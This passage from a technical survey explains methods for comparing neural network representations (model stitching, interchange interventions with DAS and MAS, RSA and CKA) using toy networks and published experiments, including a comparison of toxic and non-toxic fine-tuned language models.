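Task-loss matching can use either the true labels or the outputs of the receiving network, B, as training targets. These differ mainly on inputs that B gets wrong. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both, found the results highly correlated, and mostly used B's outputs. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report that the two can behave differently. They also score stitched networks by agreement with B on each input instead of by accuracy, because two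 equally accurate networks can err on different images. Agreement more directly measures whether A's activity can replace B's.

Grant fits the map to the source network's outputs. His networks were more than 99.99% accurate on their counting tasks, so the source's and receiver's answers were both practically the same as the correct ones. The choice between fitting to the source's outputs and fitting to the receiver's matters more when the two networks do different tasks. Suppose the source has the same layer as P, with (a, 3b), but its readout returns b. A map fitted to P's outputs keeps a in the first unit, and P still returns a. A map fitted to the source's outputs moves b into P's first unit, and P returns b on every input. Both fits succeed perfectly, but the first shows that the source holds what P needs for its own task, while the second shows that P's later layers can express what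 the source does.

Direct matching needs neither labels nor B's later layers. If the matrices X_A and X_B hold the recordings of the two layers, the best linear map can be computed exactly as S = X_A⁺X_B, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion. The researcher can then report how well the map predicts B's activity and how accurate the stitched network is. These two measures can rank sources in opposite orders. From the source that stores only a, the best prediction of P's activity is (a, 0). It misses b, which makes up 90% of the variance, so R² is 0.1, but the stitched network is right on every input. From the source that stores only b, the best prediction is (0, 3b), which gives an R² of 0.9, but the stitched network is right on only half the inputs.

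In an earlier, related experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi turned photographs upside down and fitted a map to undo the effect on AlexNet's activity. In the first two layers, direct matching restored classification about as well as task-loss matching and needed fewer images. From the third layer on, direct matching still reproduced the original activity more closely, but task-loss matching gave a much lower classification error. Csiszárik and colleagues also found layers where direct matching severely reduced accuracy and task-loss matching preserved it. A failure of direct matching therefore does not show that B's later layers cannot use A's activity, because the map may have used its limited capacity to reproduce features that don't affect those layers' output.

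Errors can also grow between the cut and the output. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched much larger vision networks, including DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. After direct matching, the mapped activity was very close to B's at the cut, but the gap was far larger by the final layer, especially when an early cut left many frozen layers to pass through. They therefore fitted the map to match B's final features. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose another intermediate target, the average mismatch over all layers from the cut to the second-to-last.

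Success under direct matching is stronger evidence of similarity than success under task-loss matching, because the fit doesn't use B's later layers and so can't exploit their peculiarities. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) recommends direct matching for this reason.

### Why the map must be weak

A sufficiently powerful map could do the task itself, so the result would reflect the map's abilities rather than the source activity. The map could identify what the image shows from any activity that still contains the image's information, then convert the answer into a form B's later layers can use. Even raw pixels would then count as similar to B's last layer.

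Most researchers therefore restrict S to linear or affine maps, and for images they usually restrict it further, to a 1×1 convolution. A convolutional layer holds a grid of positions, each with the same number of values, called channels. A 1×1 convolution applies the same small affine map to the channels at every position and cannot move information between positions. Between two layers with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, it has 4,160 numbers to fit (64 × 64 weights and 64 constants), while an unrestricted linear map would have almost 17 million. If the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity first resize one to match the other. In a transformer, the equivalent is to apply the same map to every token.

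A 1×1 convolution can also merge with the convolutional layer next to it. Bansal and colleagues note that the stitched network then has exactly the same architecture as the originals, so it has no extra depth for computing anything new.

They describe stitching as a compromise between two tests that don't work. Plugging in the activity without any map is too strict, since it fails even for two identical networks whose units are in a different order. Retraining all of B's later layers is too lenient. When they did this with a ResNet, the test could fail to distinguish a trained source from an untrained one. A linear probe on the source's activity would be simpler than either, but it underrates early layers, where the categories are not yet linearly separable. Stitching avoids this problem because B's later layers do the remaining nonlinear processing.

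### Controls

Restricting the map does not guarantee that it contributes nothing, so researchers check this with several controls.

If B does well on the activity of a network with random weights, then a trained source's success at the same layer is little evidence about what the two networks have learned. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained sources at late cuts but a low one at early cuts, which weakens the evidence from early layers in general. A random first layer passes on most of the image, and a small map followed by B's remaining layers can apparently use it well. AlexNet's easy exchange of first layers is therefore compatible with a generic learned code, but it is not strong evidence for one.

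Mai and colleagues needed to stitch each network to itself as a control because neither had been trained on the test task, classifying satellite images. Part of any improvement would therefore come from the map learning that task. With a simple linear classifier on top, SigLIP2 reached 53.5%. With DINOv2's early layers stitched in at layer 22 of 24, it reached 71.8%, an apparent gain of 18 points. But with the same kind of map inserted into each network alone, DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP2 68.9%, so only about 2 of the 18 points came from combining the networks.

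A stitching result that depends heavily on the kind of map used should not count as a property of the two networks. Bansal and colleagues widened their convolution from 1×1 to 9×9, so that it could combine neighbouring positions, and the error hardly changed. However, their sources already worked well with the smallest map, which left little to improve. Mai and colleagues found a larger effect when they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2. At layer 2, a linear map gave 26.1% accuracy and a small two-layer network gave 51.7%. At layer 22, the figures were 69.6% and 71.8%. The two networks look incompatible at layer 2 under a linear map but fairly compatible under a slightly stronger one, so a claim about their compatibility at that layer has to specify the map.

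A map of rank k reduces the source's activity to k numbers, so varying k shows how much of that activity the task needs. Csiszárik and colleagues tried ranks 4, 8 and 16 and found that task-loss matching beat direct matching at the same rank. Using a copy of P as the source shows why. With rank 2, both methods can reproduce the whole layer. With rank 1, direct matching keeps b, which has nine times the variance of a, and the stitched network falls to 50%, while task-loss matching keeps a and stays at 100%. Grant found that maps of rank 2 were almost perfect for his counting networks. This shows that two directions of the source's activity are enough to drive the receiver, but not whether the rest of the two layers has anything in common.

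Fitting the map from several starting points helps because task-loss matching adjusts the map in small steps and can get stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted maps from 50 random starting points and 50 times from the direct-matching solution. Some of the random starts ended in poor maps, while the direct-matching start did consistently well. For the same layer-2 stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2, with the same kind of map, Mai and colleagues got 25.1% accuracy from a random start and 51.7% when they first fitted the map to SigLIP2's final features. A measured accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what the source's activity could support. A high penalty may mean that the source lacks the information, that no weak map can bring it into the right form, or that the fit failed to find a weak map that works.

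### Why stitching has a direction

Stitching from A into B tests whether B's later layers can use the output of A's early layers. Stitching from B into A uses the other half of each network, so the two results can differ. RSA and CKA each compare two tables, and the order of the tables doesn't affect the result.

Suppose one network stores only a and returns a, while another has P's layer, (a, 3b), and returns b. The smaller network can use the larger layer's activity, since the map only has to pick out a. When the larger network receives the smaller layer's activity, the penalty is 50 points, because that layer contains no information about b. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.11 in either order.

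Stitching can improve a network in one direction but not the other. Bansal and colleagues found that a wide network's early layers improved a narrow network, but not the reverse. CKA between their narrowest and widest networks was between 0.7 and 0.9, which doesn't show which network has the better representation. Mai and colleagues found a similar imbalance with CLIP, an older network trained on images and text. CLIP was weaker than the other networks on their task. Strong sources worked well with CLIP's later layers. When CLIP was the source, the stitched networks did better than CLIP alone but worse than the stronger receiving network. Mai and colleagues suggest that weak early layers lose information that no later layer can recover. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

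Stitching has a direction, so a full comparison takes two fits per pair of networks. Ten networks require 90 trained maps at each layer, while RSA requires 45 scores and no training. Low penalties in both directions still do not show that the two layers correspond one to one, because the researcher fits the two maps separately and neither has to undo the other. Grant addresses both problems with Model Alignment Search (MAS), which learns one invertible map per network and uses it in every direction.

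## How do interchange interventions narrow the test to the activity that drives behaviour?

Stitching replaces the receiving network's whole state at the point where the two networks are joined, so a successful stitch does not show which part of the activity drives the network's behaviour. An interchange intervention replaces only part of the activity. If researchers can predict how this should change the output, they can test whether that part plays a particular role.

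### Swapping part of one network's activity

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first and then add z. To test this, a researcher picks the units she thinks store x + y. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activity of those units, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If she is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

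Other outputs would count against the guess. An output of 6, the ordinary answer for (1, 2, 3), would mean the swap had no effect. An output of 15 would suggest the units carry the whole sum, and an output of 9 would suggest they carry only x, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

The prediction has to hold for every ordered pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share that match the prediction, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), if IIA is 1 for every variable, all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the program that supplies the predictions.

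### Swapping directions instead of units

Swapping whole units works only if some units store the variable and nothing else. In the rotated version of network P, the units store (a − 3b)/√2 and (a + 3b)/√2, and the readout recovers a from their sum. Suppose the input has a = −1 and b = 1, and a researcher replaces the first unit's value with its value on an input with a = 1 and b = 1. The output should change from −1 to 1, but it changes to 0. Over all pairs of inputs, the output has the same sign as the source's a only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

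The swap works if the researcher first rotates both activity vectors back, so that their coordinates are a and 3b. She then exchanges the first coordinate, rotates the result forward and runs the rest of the network. The output always equals the source's a. Exchanging the second coordinate never changes the output, because b lies in the behavioural null space.

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learn it with a method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). The altered activity is

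h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source].

Here h_target is the activity that the researcher interrupts, h_source is the activity on another input, Q is a rotation, and I is the identity matrix. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to exchange and zeros for the others, and the researcher chooses how many to exchange. For many pairs of inputs, the program gives the output that should follow the swap. Training adjusts Q, with the network's weights frozen, so that the network gives that output as often as possible.

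Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The natural program first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. For these two intermediate results, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search through groups of whole units reached 0.60 and guessing gives 0.50. An alternative program that stores the identity of the first object scored about 0.50, so the network seems to store the relation between the objects.

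Even a perfect IIA needs a further check, as a second experiment shows. BERT, a language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails the other. But a further search within those coordinates found parts that encoded the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Replacing both words' identities also replaces the relation between them, so the swap succeeds even if the network computes the relation only in a later layer. The same check found no such parts in the network that compared objects.

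The search can also find a usable rotation by chance. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with 16 input numbers. In small networks the IIA was no better than guessing, but it rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A high IIA in a very wide layer is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the IIA of an untrained network of the same width.

### Replacing a count of 3 with a count of 5

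Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied DAS to networks that count symbols and then give the same number of responses. A trigger symbol marks the change from reading to responding. The candidate program tracks a count, which goes up by one with each symbol and down by one with each response, and a phase, which records whether the network is reading or responding. The program stops when the count reaches zero during the response phase.

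Suppose a network has read four symbols and the trigger and has produced one response, so its count is 3. In a separate run, it has read five symbols but no trigger, so its count is 5. A researcher replaces the values of the coordinates that supposedly hold the count in the first run with those from the second. If these coordinates hold only the count, the network should produce five more responses and stop. If it produces three, either the swap missed the count or the network recomputes it from the earlier symbols. If it goes back to reading, the swap has also changed the phase. Grant and colleagues scored a trial as correct only if all the remaining responses and the end of the sequence were right.

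They mainly studied two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and carry information forward in a state vector. They also tested a rival program that counts symbols and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. They fitted both rotations and more flexible affine maps, which can stretch the activity. The table gives the IIA for the running count and for the rival program's count of symbols.

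| Network and task | Running count, rotation | Separate count, rotation | Running count, affine map | Separate count, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, responses use a new symbol | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GRU, responses reuse the same symbol | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, responses use a new symbol | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, responses reuse the same symbol | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

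When responses use a new symbol, the running count scores clearly higher than the other program with rotations. With affine maps, both programs score high and differ little. The running count is the number of symbols minus the number of responses, and an affine map can compute that difference itself. A high score with a flexible map can therefore show that a variable is recoverable and can control the network, even if the network doesn't keep the variable separate. A third program, which tracks progress along a fixed interval, fit less well even with affine maps, reaching only 72% and 89% on the two versions of the task.

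The same experiments show that choosing units by correlation can mislead. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely. Exchanging the activity of both produced the behaviour predicted for the new count in only 40% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

Swaps succeeded less often when the numbers were large or far apart, so replacing 3 with 5 is one of the easier cases. In small transformers, the IIA for the running count was only 0.11 to 0.13. Grant and colleagues conclude that these networks recompute the count at each step and so have no stored total to replace.

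### Exchanging activity between two networks

Model Alignment Search (MAS) extends the swap to several networks. The map that Grant fits for network i, Q_i, rotates the activity and multiplies it by one number, so that differences in overall scale don't matter. To put activity from network j into network i, the researcher computes

h_i,new = Q_i⁻¹[(I − D_i) Q_i h_i,target + D_j Q_j h_j,source].

If the layers differ in size, she adds zeros or drops coordinates to make the vectors fit. If i and j are the same network, this is the DAS intervention, apart from the scaling. In the counting example, if one network holds a count of 5 and another a count of 3, the second network should produce five more responses after the swap.

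The training labels depend on what the researcher wants to exchange. If she wants to exchange everything that drives behaviour, the correct output after a swap is whatever the source network would have produced next, so she does not need a program. To exchange only the count, she needs a program to determine what the receiving network should do with the new value.

For n networks, MAS minimises the average error over all directions:

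L = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j L(i, j),

where L(i, j) is the error after activity from network j goes into network i. With two networks there are four directions: each network into the other, and each into itself. Grant also describes a variant for a network that researchers can record but not alter.

The swaps within each network push the maps to separate the activity that drives behaviour from the rest, though they do not guarantee a clean separation. In P, swapping b between two inputs never changes the answer. If P's map put b in the exchanged coordinate, the answers after swaps within P would therefore be wrong half the time, and training would move the map towards a.

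Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction because MAS is meant to find a correspondence that works both ways. If three directions scored 98% and the fourth scored 40%, the reported score would be 40%, while an average of 83.5% would make the failure hard to see. A low score alone does not show which direction failed, so the problem could lie between the networks or within one of them.

### What a stitching map may do that MAS may not

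The algebra shows where MAS is stricter. Suppose the maps have separated each network's activity into a part u that drives behaviour and a remainder r. Network 1 is the source and network 2 the receiver. A linear stitching map sets

u₂ = W₁₁u₁ + W₁₂r₁ and r₂ = W₂₁u₁ + W₂₂r₁,

where the four W matrices contain the fitted weights. MAS sets u₂ = u₁ and leaves r₂ as it was.

The term W₁₂r₁ lets stitching use the source's behavioural null space. Suppose P is the source, and the receiving network stores b and returns it. A stitching map fitted to the correct answers can turn 3b into b, which makes the stitched network correct on every input even though 3b never affects P's own output.

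MAS could not use b as P's contribution, since swapping b within P has no effect. But it could put P's a where the other network stores b, and that network would then output P's answers. The reverse swap would also work, so MAS would give a perfect score to two networks that do different tasks. When all the activity that drives behaviour is exchanged, a high score shows that this activity plays the same role in both networks, here as the value to output, but not that it holds the same information about the input.

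Stitching also replaces r₂. The map needs to produce only one working state for each behaviour and does not have to reproduce the normal variation in the receiver's activity. With P as the receiver, a map can always send (a, 0), although P's second unit is never 0 in ordinary use. MAS would replace a and keep P's value of 3b. But combining parts from different runs can still create activity that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

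This extra strictness depends on exchanging only some of the coordinates. If D selects all of them, none of the receiver's own state remains, and the two maps combine into a single stitching map, Q₂⁻¹Q₁. Even with fewer coordinates, Grant does not guarantee that the exchanged part excludes all irrelevant activity. The maps can leave some of r in u, and then the algebra above does not hold. Grant tries to limit this problem by using as few coordinates as possible.

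Grant varied the number of exchanged coordinates in counting GRUs, whose states have 128 numbers, to find how few are enough. MAS and DAS could transfer the behaviour with as few as four dimensions, whereas stitching needed only rank 2. The scores are not fully comparable, because Grant reports the score for the worst direction for MAS and only the trained direction for stitching. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since DAS has only one direction and still needed about four dimensions. A partial swap has to remove every trace of the old count that could still affect the output, while stitching overwrites the old state completely.

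MAS also needs only n maps to compare n networks, while stitching in both directions needs n(n − 1). For ten networks, MAS needs 10 maps, stitching needs 90, and fitting one invertible map per pair would need 45. For two networks, MAS and stitching both need two. MAS does not reduce computation by the same factor, because its loss for ten networks still averages over 100 directions. Grant tested only two networks at a time and notes that adding more could make the fit worse.

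### Do networks with different number tasks share a count?

Two networks can both store a number but in different ways. Grant compared GRUs trained on ordinary counting, where the number of responses should equal the number of symbols, with GRUs trained on two variants. In the modulo task, the correct number of responses is the remainder after dividing the number of symbols by 4. In the rounding task, it is the number of symbols rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. After seven symbols, the counting network should give seven responses, the modulo network three and the rounding network six.

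The swap exchanges the count, but each network still applies its own rule. Suppose a count of 5 from a counting network is put into a modulo network that is still reading its input, and the trigger comes next. The modulo network should give one response, because 5 leaves a remainder of 1.

DAS found a single numeric variable in the networks for all three tasks. The DAS score is roughly what MAS would achieve if two networks stored numbers in the same way. MAS scores between networks with different tasks were lower, so Grant concludes that how a network stores the count depends on the task. More precisely, MAS found no map, using rotations and changes of scale, that made the counts interchangeable. The earlier results with affine maps suggest that a more flexible map might have given higher scores, but it would also have been a weaker test.

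Grant also included networks trained on the version of the counting task in which responses reuse the same symbol. A low score for these networks is harder to interpret. In the earlier study, a rotation isolated the running count in such GRUs only 37% of the time, so a swap between two networks may fail because the method can't isolate the count in one of them.

Another comparison used GRUs that do arithmetic. They read the number of operations to come and a starting value, then add or subtract numbers one at a time, so they must track the running total and the number of operations left. The count from the counting networks was interchangeable with the number of operations left, but much less so with the running total. Part of this gap arose because the total can reach 20, while there are at most ten operations. When Grant restricted the total to values from 1 to 10, its score rose a great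 deal but remained lower. The count and the number of operations left both change by one at each step, while the total can change by more, so these networks may store numbers differently for counting than for arithmetic.

These tasks are small, and Grant trained only two networks per task, plus two more for comparisons within a task. The networks made almost no errors, so poor learning is unlikely to explain a failed swap. However, two networks per task is a small sample for a general claim about how a task shapes the way networks represent numbers.

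### Toxic and non-toxic language models

Grant's largest test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. He fine-tuned three copies on toxic text and three on non-toxic text, then used MAS to compare pairs of them. The idea was that a developer might one day diagnose a new model by comparing its internal activity with that of models known to be toxic or harmless.

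A transformer can attend to all earlier positions, so exchanging the activity at one position may have little effect. Grant therefore exchanged activity at every position from the start of a text up to a randomly chosen point. The score was the share of the source model's subsequent tokens that the receiving model predicted correctly. This is more lenient than the scoring in the counting tasks, which required the whole sequence to be correct.

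Toxic models scored higher with one another than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models did not match one another significantly better than they matched toxic ones. A measure that sorted models by toxicity should have found more similarity within each group than between the two, so the result supports at most a one-sided test. A close match with known toxic models might be a warning sign, but a poor match with non-toxic models would be weak evidence that a model is toxic.

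The scores may also reflect how predictable each model's text is. After the swap, the receiving model read the source model's text as it went along and could predict many of the tokens from that text alone. If toxic models write more predictable text, they would score higher with one another even without any special similarity in how they produce it. Because all the models started from the same weights and Grant knew in advance which were toxic, the study does not yet show that MAS could identify a toxic model of unknown origin.

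## Why can two networks have similar geometry and still fail to exchange activity?

Two networks can exchange activity only if the source network's activity contains the information the receiving network needs, in a form the stitching map can convert, and the researcher inserts it where the receiving network will use it. Similar geometry does not guarantee these conditions. A large nuisance feature can make the geometry of two layers look almost identical without helping to meet any of them.

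### Network T

Each input has three features, a, b and c, and each feature is either 1 or −1. Network P represents the input as (a, 3b) and outputs a. Network T represents it as (ac, c, 3b) and outputs the product of its first two units, ac × c, which equals a because c × c is always 1. P and T therefore give the same output for all eight inputs, and b does not affect the output of either network.

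Their distances are also nearly the same:

| Features that differ | Number of pairs | Squared distance in P | Squared distance in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only c | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| a, with or without c | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Only b | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| b and c | 4 | 36 | 44 |
| a and b, with or without c | 8 | 40 | 40 |

The squared distances are the same in both networks except for the eight pairs in which c differs and a does not, where they differ by only 8. A difference in b adds 36 to the squared distance in both networks. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of squared distances is 0.98.

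Linear CKA is also 0.98. Over the eight inputs, a, b, c and ac are uncorrelated with one another, so only features stored in both layers add to the numerator. The only such feature is b, which has a variance of 9 in each layer, so the numerator is 9 × 9 = 81. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two layers' sums of squared variances, which are 1² + 9² = 82 for P and 1² + 1² + 9² = 83 for T. This gives 81/√(82 × 83), or 0.98.

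All of the CKA score comes from a feature that neither network uses. If a researcher chose only the four inputs with b = 1, CKA would fall to 0. RSA would fall to −1, because the inputs closest together in P would be the farthest apart in T.

Stitching T into P fails even with all eight inputs. P's readout returns the first unit, so the map must give that unit the same sign as a. T's first two units, ac and c, are equal when a is 1 and different when a is −1. For a fixed b, an affine map computes w₁ac + w₂c + w₀, where w₀ includes b's contribution. To be right on all four combinations of ac and c, its output would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the outputs for each pair of combinations sum to 2w₀, which can't be both positive and negative, so the map gets at least one combination wrong. This holds for each value of b, so the map is right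 on at most six of the eight inputs, or 75%. The map ac + c − 1 reaches this limit.

A standard fit would do worse, because a is uncorrelated with everything T stores. The affine map with the smallest squared error therefore sets P's first unit to 0 for every input, and P performs at chance. Direct matching would still give an R² of 0.9, because it reproduces 3b perfectly.

Stitching works perfectly in the other direction. The map turns (a, 3b) into (a, 1, 3b), and T's readout returns a × 1 = a. T produces this same state by itself whenever c is 1, so the map does not rely on unnatural activity. However, the map needs the added constant. With a purely linear map, flipping the signs of a and b would flip the signs of both of T's first two units. Their product would stay the same when the answer should change, so the stitched network would be right only half the time. For the same reason, MAS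 with rotations and changes of scale would do no better than guessing in either direction between P and T.

T's first two units determine a exactly, so the two layers have the same task information even though the affine map from T into P fails. A slightly stronger map could extract a, since |ac + c| − 1 always equals a, and a small network with one hidden layer can compute an absolute value. P has already computed a at the cut, while T leaves that step to its readout. The affine map's failure reveals this difference, which the stronger map would hide by computing a itself.

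Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues discuss as an extreme case, shows how far a layer's format can depart from its content. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each intermediate result stays encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same result as the ordinary calculation. A simple stitching map could not convert such a result into a form an ordinary network can use, even though the encrypted system holds and uses all the information. Computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learning systems tend towards simpler formats.

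### Different features that produce the same distances

P and T both store b, but two networks can also have matching distances while relying on different features, if those features vary together across the inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

Dujmović and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses two mathematical functions in place of networks. The similarity of two representations depends on the straight-line distance between the inputs in the first function, and on the angle between them in the second. In a made-up set of birds and bicycles, inputs that are far apart also lie at a wide angle, so the RSA score is high. In a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle don't increase together, and the score is low. They call this dependence on the inputs the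 modulation effect. P and T show the effect when the researcher holds b constant.

The next test used trained networks. One VGG-16, a standard image classifier, learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Other VGG-16 networks learned from the same photographs with one pixel changed, and the position of that pixel indicated the category. These networks came to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was missing. The ordinary network was equally accurate in both cases.

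The researchers chose the pixel positions in three ways. In the first version, categories that were far apart in the ordinary network's activity also had pixels that were far apart in the image. In the second, the two sets of distances were unrelated, and in the third they were negatively correlated. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the first version of the pixel network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The other two versions scored much lower. Without the pixel, all three scored low.

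The pixel networks all solved the same easy problem, but only those whose pixel positions copied the ordinary network's distances scored as similar to it. Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar learned representations with different classifiers on top would not explain why the score depended on where they placed the pixels.

The same method worked with brain recordings. In one study, the researchers added small patches to pictures that monkeys had seen, and positioned them to copy the distances between the responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied on the patches matched the monkey data as well as one trained on ImageNet and the original pictures. In another study, they positioned pixels by category alone, without copying any brain distances. Pixels for animate things were near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were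 near one another. This network matched human brain data as well as one trained on natural images. The match was significantly worse when the positions were random.

This last study matters most for real comparisons, because many natural features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. A brain that used shape and a network that used texture might therefore arrange the pictures in much the same way. But Dujmović and colleagues had to add the pixel themselves, and they acknowledge that their results do not show whether such confounds cause the similarities reported in published studies. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues for taking the possibility seriously because networks with high RSA scores fail to account for the results of most vision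 experiments in psychology.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would conclude from the high score that the two networks represent the inputs in the same way. On a view called holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, so systems with the same distances between representations match by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that these relations change with the choice of inputs, which should concern even a holist. Accepting the definition also would not make the activity exchangeable, because a readout trained on texture needs texture information whatever the distances are.

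The researchers did not stitch their networks together, so a failed exchange is expected here but untested. Whether it fails would probably also depend on the images. When the pixel is present, both layers separate the ten categories, and a fitted map might connect them successfully. On ordinary photographs, the pixel network cannot classify the objects even with its own readout.

### Changing the inputs to find what two networks share

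Holding b constant exposed the difference between P and T because the confound was known. For cases where a researcher has only a suspicion, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) proposes counterfactual RSA. The researcher computes network A's distance table as usual. For network B, she measures the distance between its representation of each original input xᵢ and its representation of a changed version of each other input, g(xⱼ):

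D_ij = d(f_B(xᵢ), f_B(g(xⱼ))).

Here f_B gives network B's representation of an input, and g is the change, such as one that alters a sentence's interpretation while keeping most of its words. She then takes the Spearman correlation between the two tables. Because D_ij and D_ji can differ, she uses all the off-diagonal entries instead of only those above the diagonal. A large drop from the ordinary RSA score means the agreement depends on what g changed.

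The ordinary Spearman score between P and T is 0.73. If g flips the sign of b in the inputs to T, the score falls to −0.84, which shows how much the agreement depends on b. Moving the pixels would have the same kind of effect with the pixel networks. But the method can only find confounds that someone thinks to change, and Dujmović and colleagues stress that the confounds in natural images are usually unknown. It also changes only the inputs, so it doesn't test whether either network could run on the other's activity.

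### Easy features that hide hard ones

Besides the confounds that come from the choice of inputs, training can skew the geometry by giving some features far more variance than others. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer was an easy, linear function of the inputs and the other a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. It needed only one linear step to get either answer from the layer just before the output, yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

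Linear CKA squares the variances, so it amplifies a tenfold difference between them. If each answer lay along a single direction, the easy answer would have about a hundred times the weight of the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard question with networks trained on only one of them. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on only the easy question and very different from those trained on only the hard one, although they shared one question with each group. Networks trained on only the hard question did not look particularly similar to one another. In a second comparison, with several easy or several hard questions, networks trained on the hard questions looked more like networks trained on the easy ones than like one another.

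Suppose a researcher relied on the first result and stitched a network trained only on the easy question into one trained on both. The receiving network's readout for the easy question would probably work, but its readout for the hard question would need information that the source network's training did not require it to keep. Lampinen and colleagues did not run this test, but they point out that the networks trained on easy questions did not solve the hard ones.

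Much of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up with more variance. Starting training with the hard question narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because there are often several ways to represent a nonlinear feature. One example is the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true, and which is also where the affine map from T into P failed. A network can draw the boundaries for it in several ways, and each way discards different information, so no map can perfectly convert one of the resulting representations into another. Having several possible representations spreads the feature's variance over many directions and makes networks that solve the same hard problem look dissimilar. Lampinen and colleagues found similar imbalances in transformers and convolutional networks, and with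 various training methods.

Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem, because the score would count directions that don't affect behaviour as much as those that do. Much of a layer's activity is noise, and in the small network with two outputs, only two dimensions of the layer affect behaviour.

Similar biases could affect comparisons with brains, where researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brains as the highest score a model could reach. If people represent easy features similarly but hard ones in incompatible ways, a model could reach that score with the easy features alone. Researchers don't yet know whether brains have such biases.

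The high scores in these experiments reflect a computation that the networks trained on both questions really did share with those trained on the easy one, but they don't show that the networks shared the rest. Interventions can lead to the same mistake. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually use correlational tools to choose what to alter, so they may only ever test the features with large variance. Intervening strongly on one feature can also mask the effect of another, which makes the first look like the only cause.

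### A stored count and a recomputed count

Networks can also differ in how they use their activity over time. Grant compared MAS with RSA and CKA on the counting task, with up to 20 symbols to count. He applied the measures to pairs of GRUs and to GRUs paired with two-layer transformers. For each pair, he examined the embeddings (the vectors a network looks up for each symbol) and the hidden states (the GRUs' state vectors and the transformers' activity after the first layer).

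The RSA comparison used 15 sequences for every count from 1 to 20 and 1,000 vectors sampled from each network. The distance between two vectors was one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The networks' distance tables were compared with Spearman correlation, and the score was averaged over ten samples. For CKA, every unit was first adjusted to have the same mean and variance, and then tables of cosines were compared.

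MAS could exchange both the embeddings and the hidden states between GRUs that differed only in their starting weights, but RSA scores were low for the embeddings. The same happened with the embeddings of GRUs and transformers. When Grant used Pearson instead of Spearman correlation on the same tables, the RSA scores rose almost to the maximum. He attributes the low scores partly to the way rank correlation treats tables whose extreme values differ.

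The embeddings are an unusual case because they depend only on the current symbol. Grant's sample could contain six symbols (a start symbol, three kinds of symbol to count, the trigger and the response), so the 1,000 vectors had only six distinct values. Most of the structure in a table of distances between these vectors is whether each distance is zero, for two copies of the same symbol, or positive, for two different symbols. Pearson correlation would capture this contrast. Spearman correlation also gives weight to the order of the positive distances, which may differ between networks for no important reason. The low embedding score is therefore weak evidence against correlational measures in general, since another correlational measure gives the expected result.

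RSA and CKA gave high scores for the hidden states of GRUs and transformers, but MAS could not reliably exchange their activity. The bias from using few inputs probably doesn't explain the high scores, because with 128 units and 1,000 inputs, the formula of Gröger and colleagues gives a CKA of only about 0.11 for unrelated noise.

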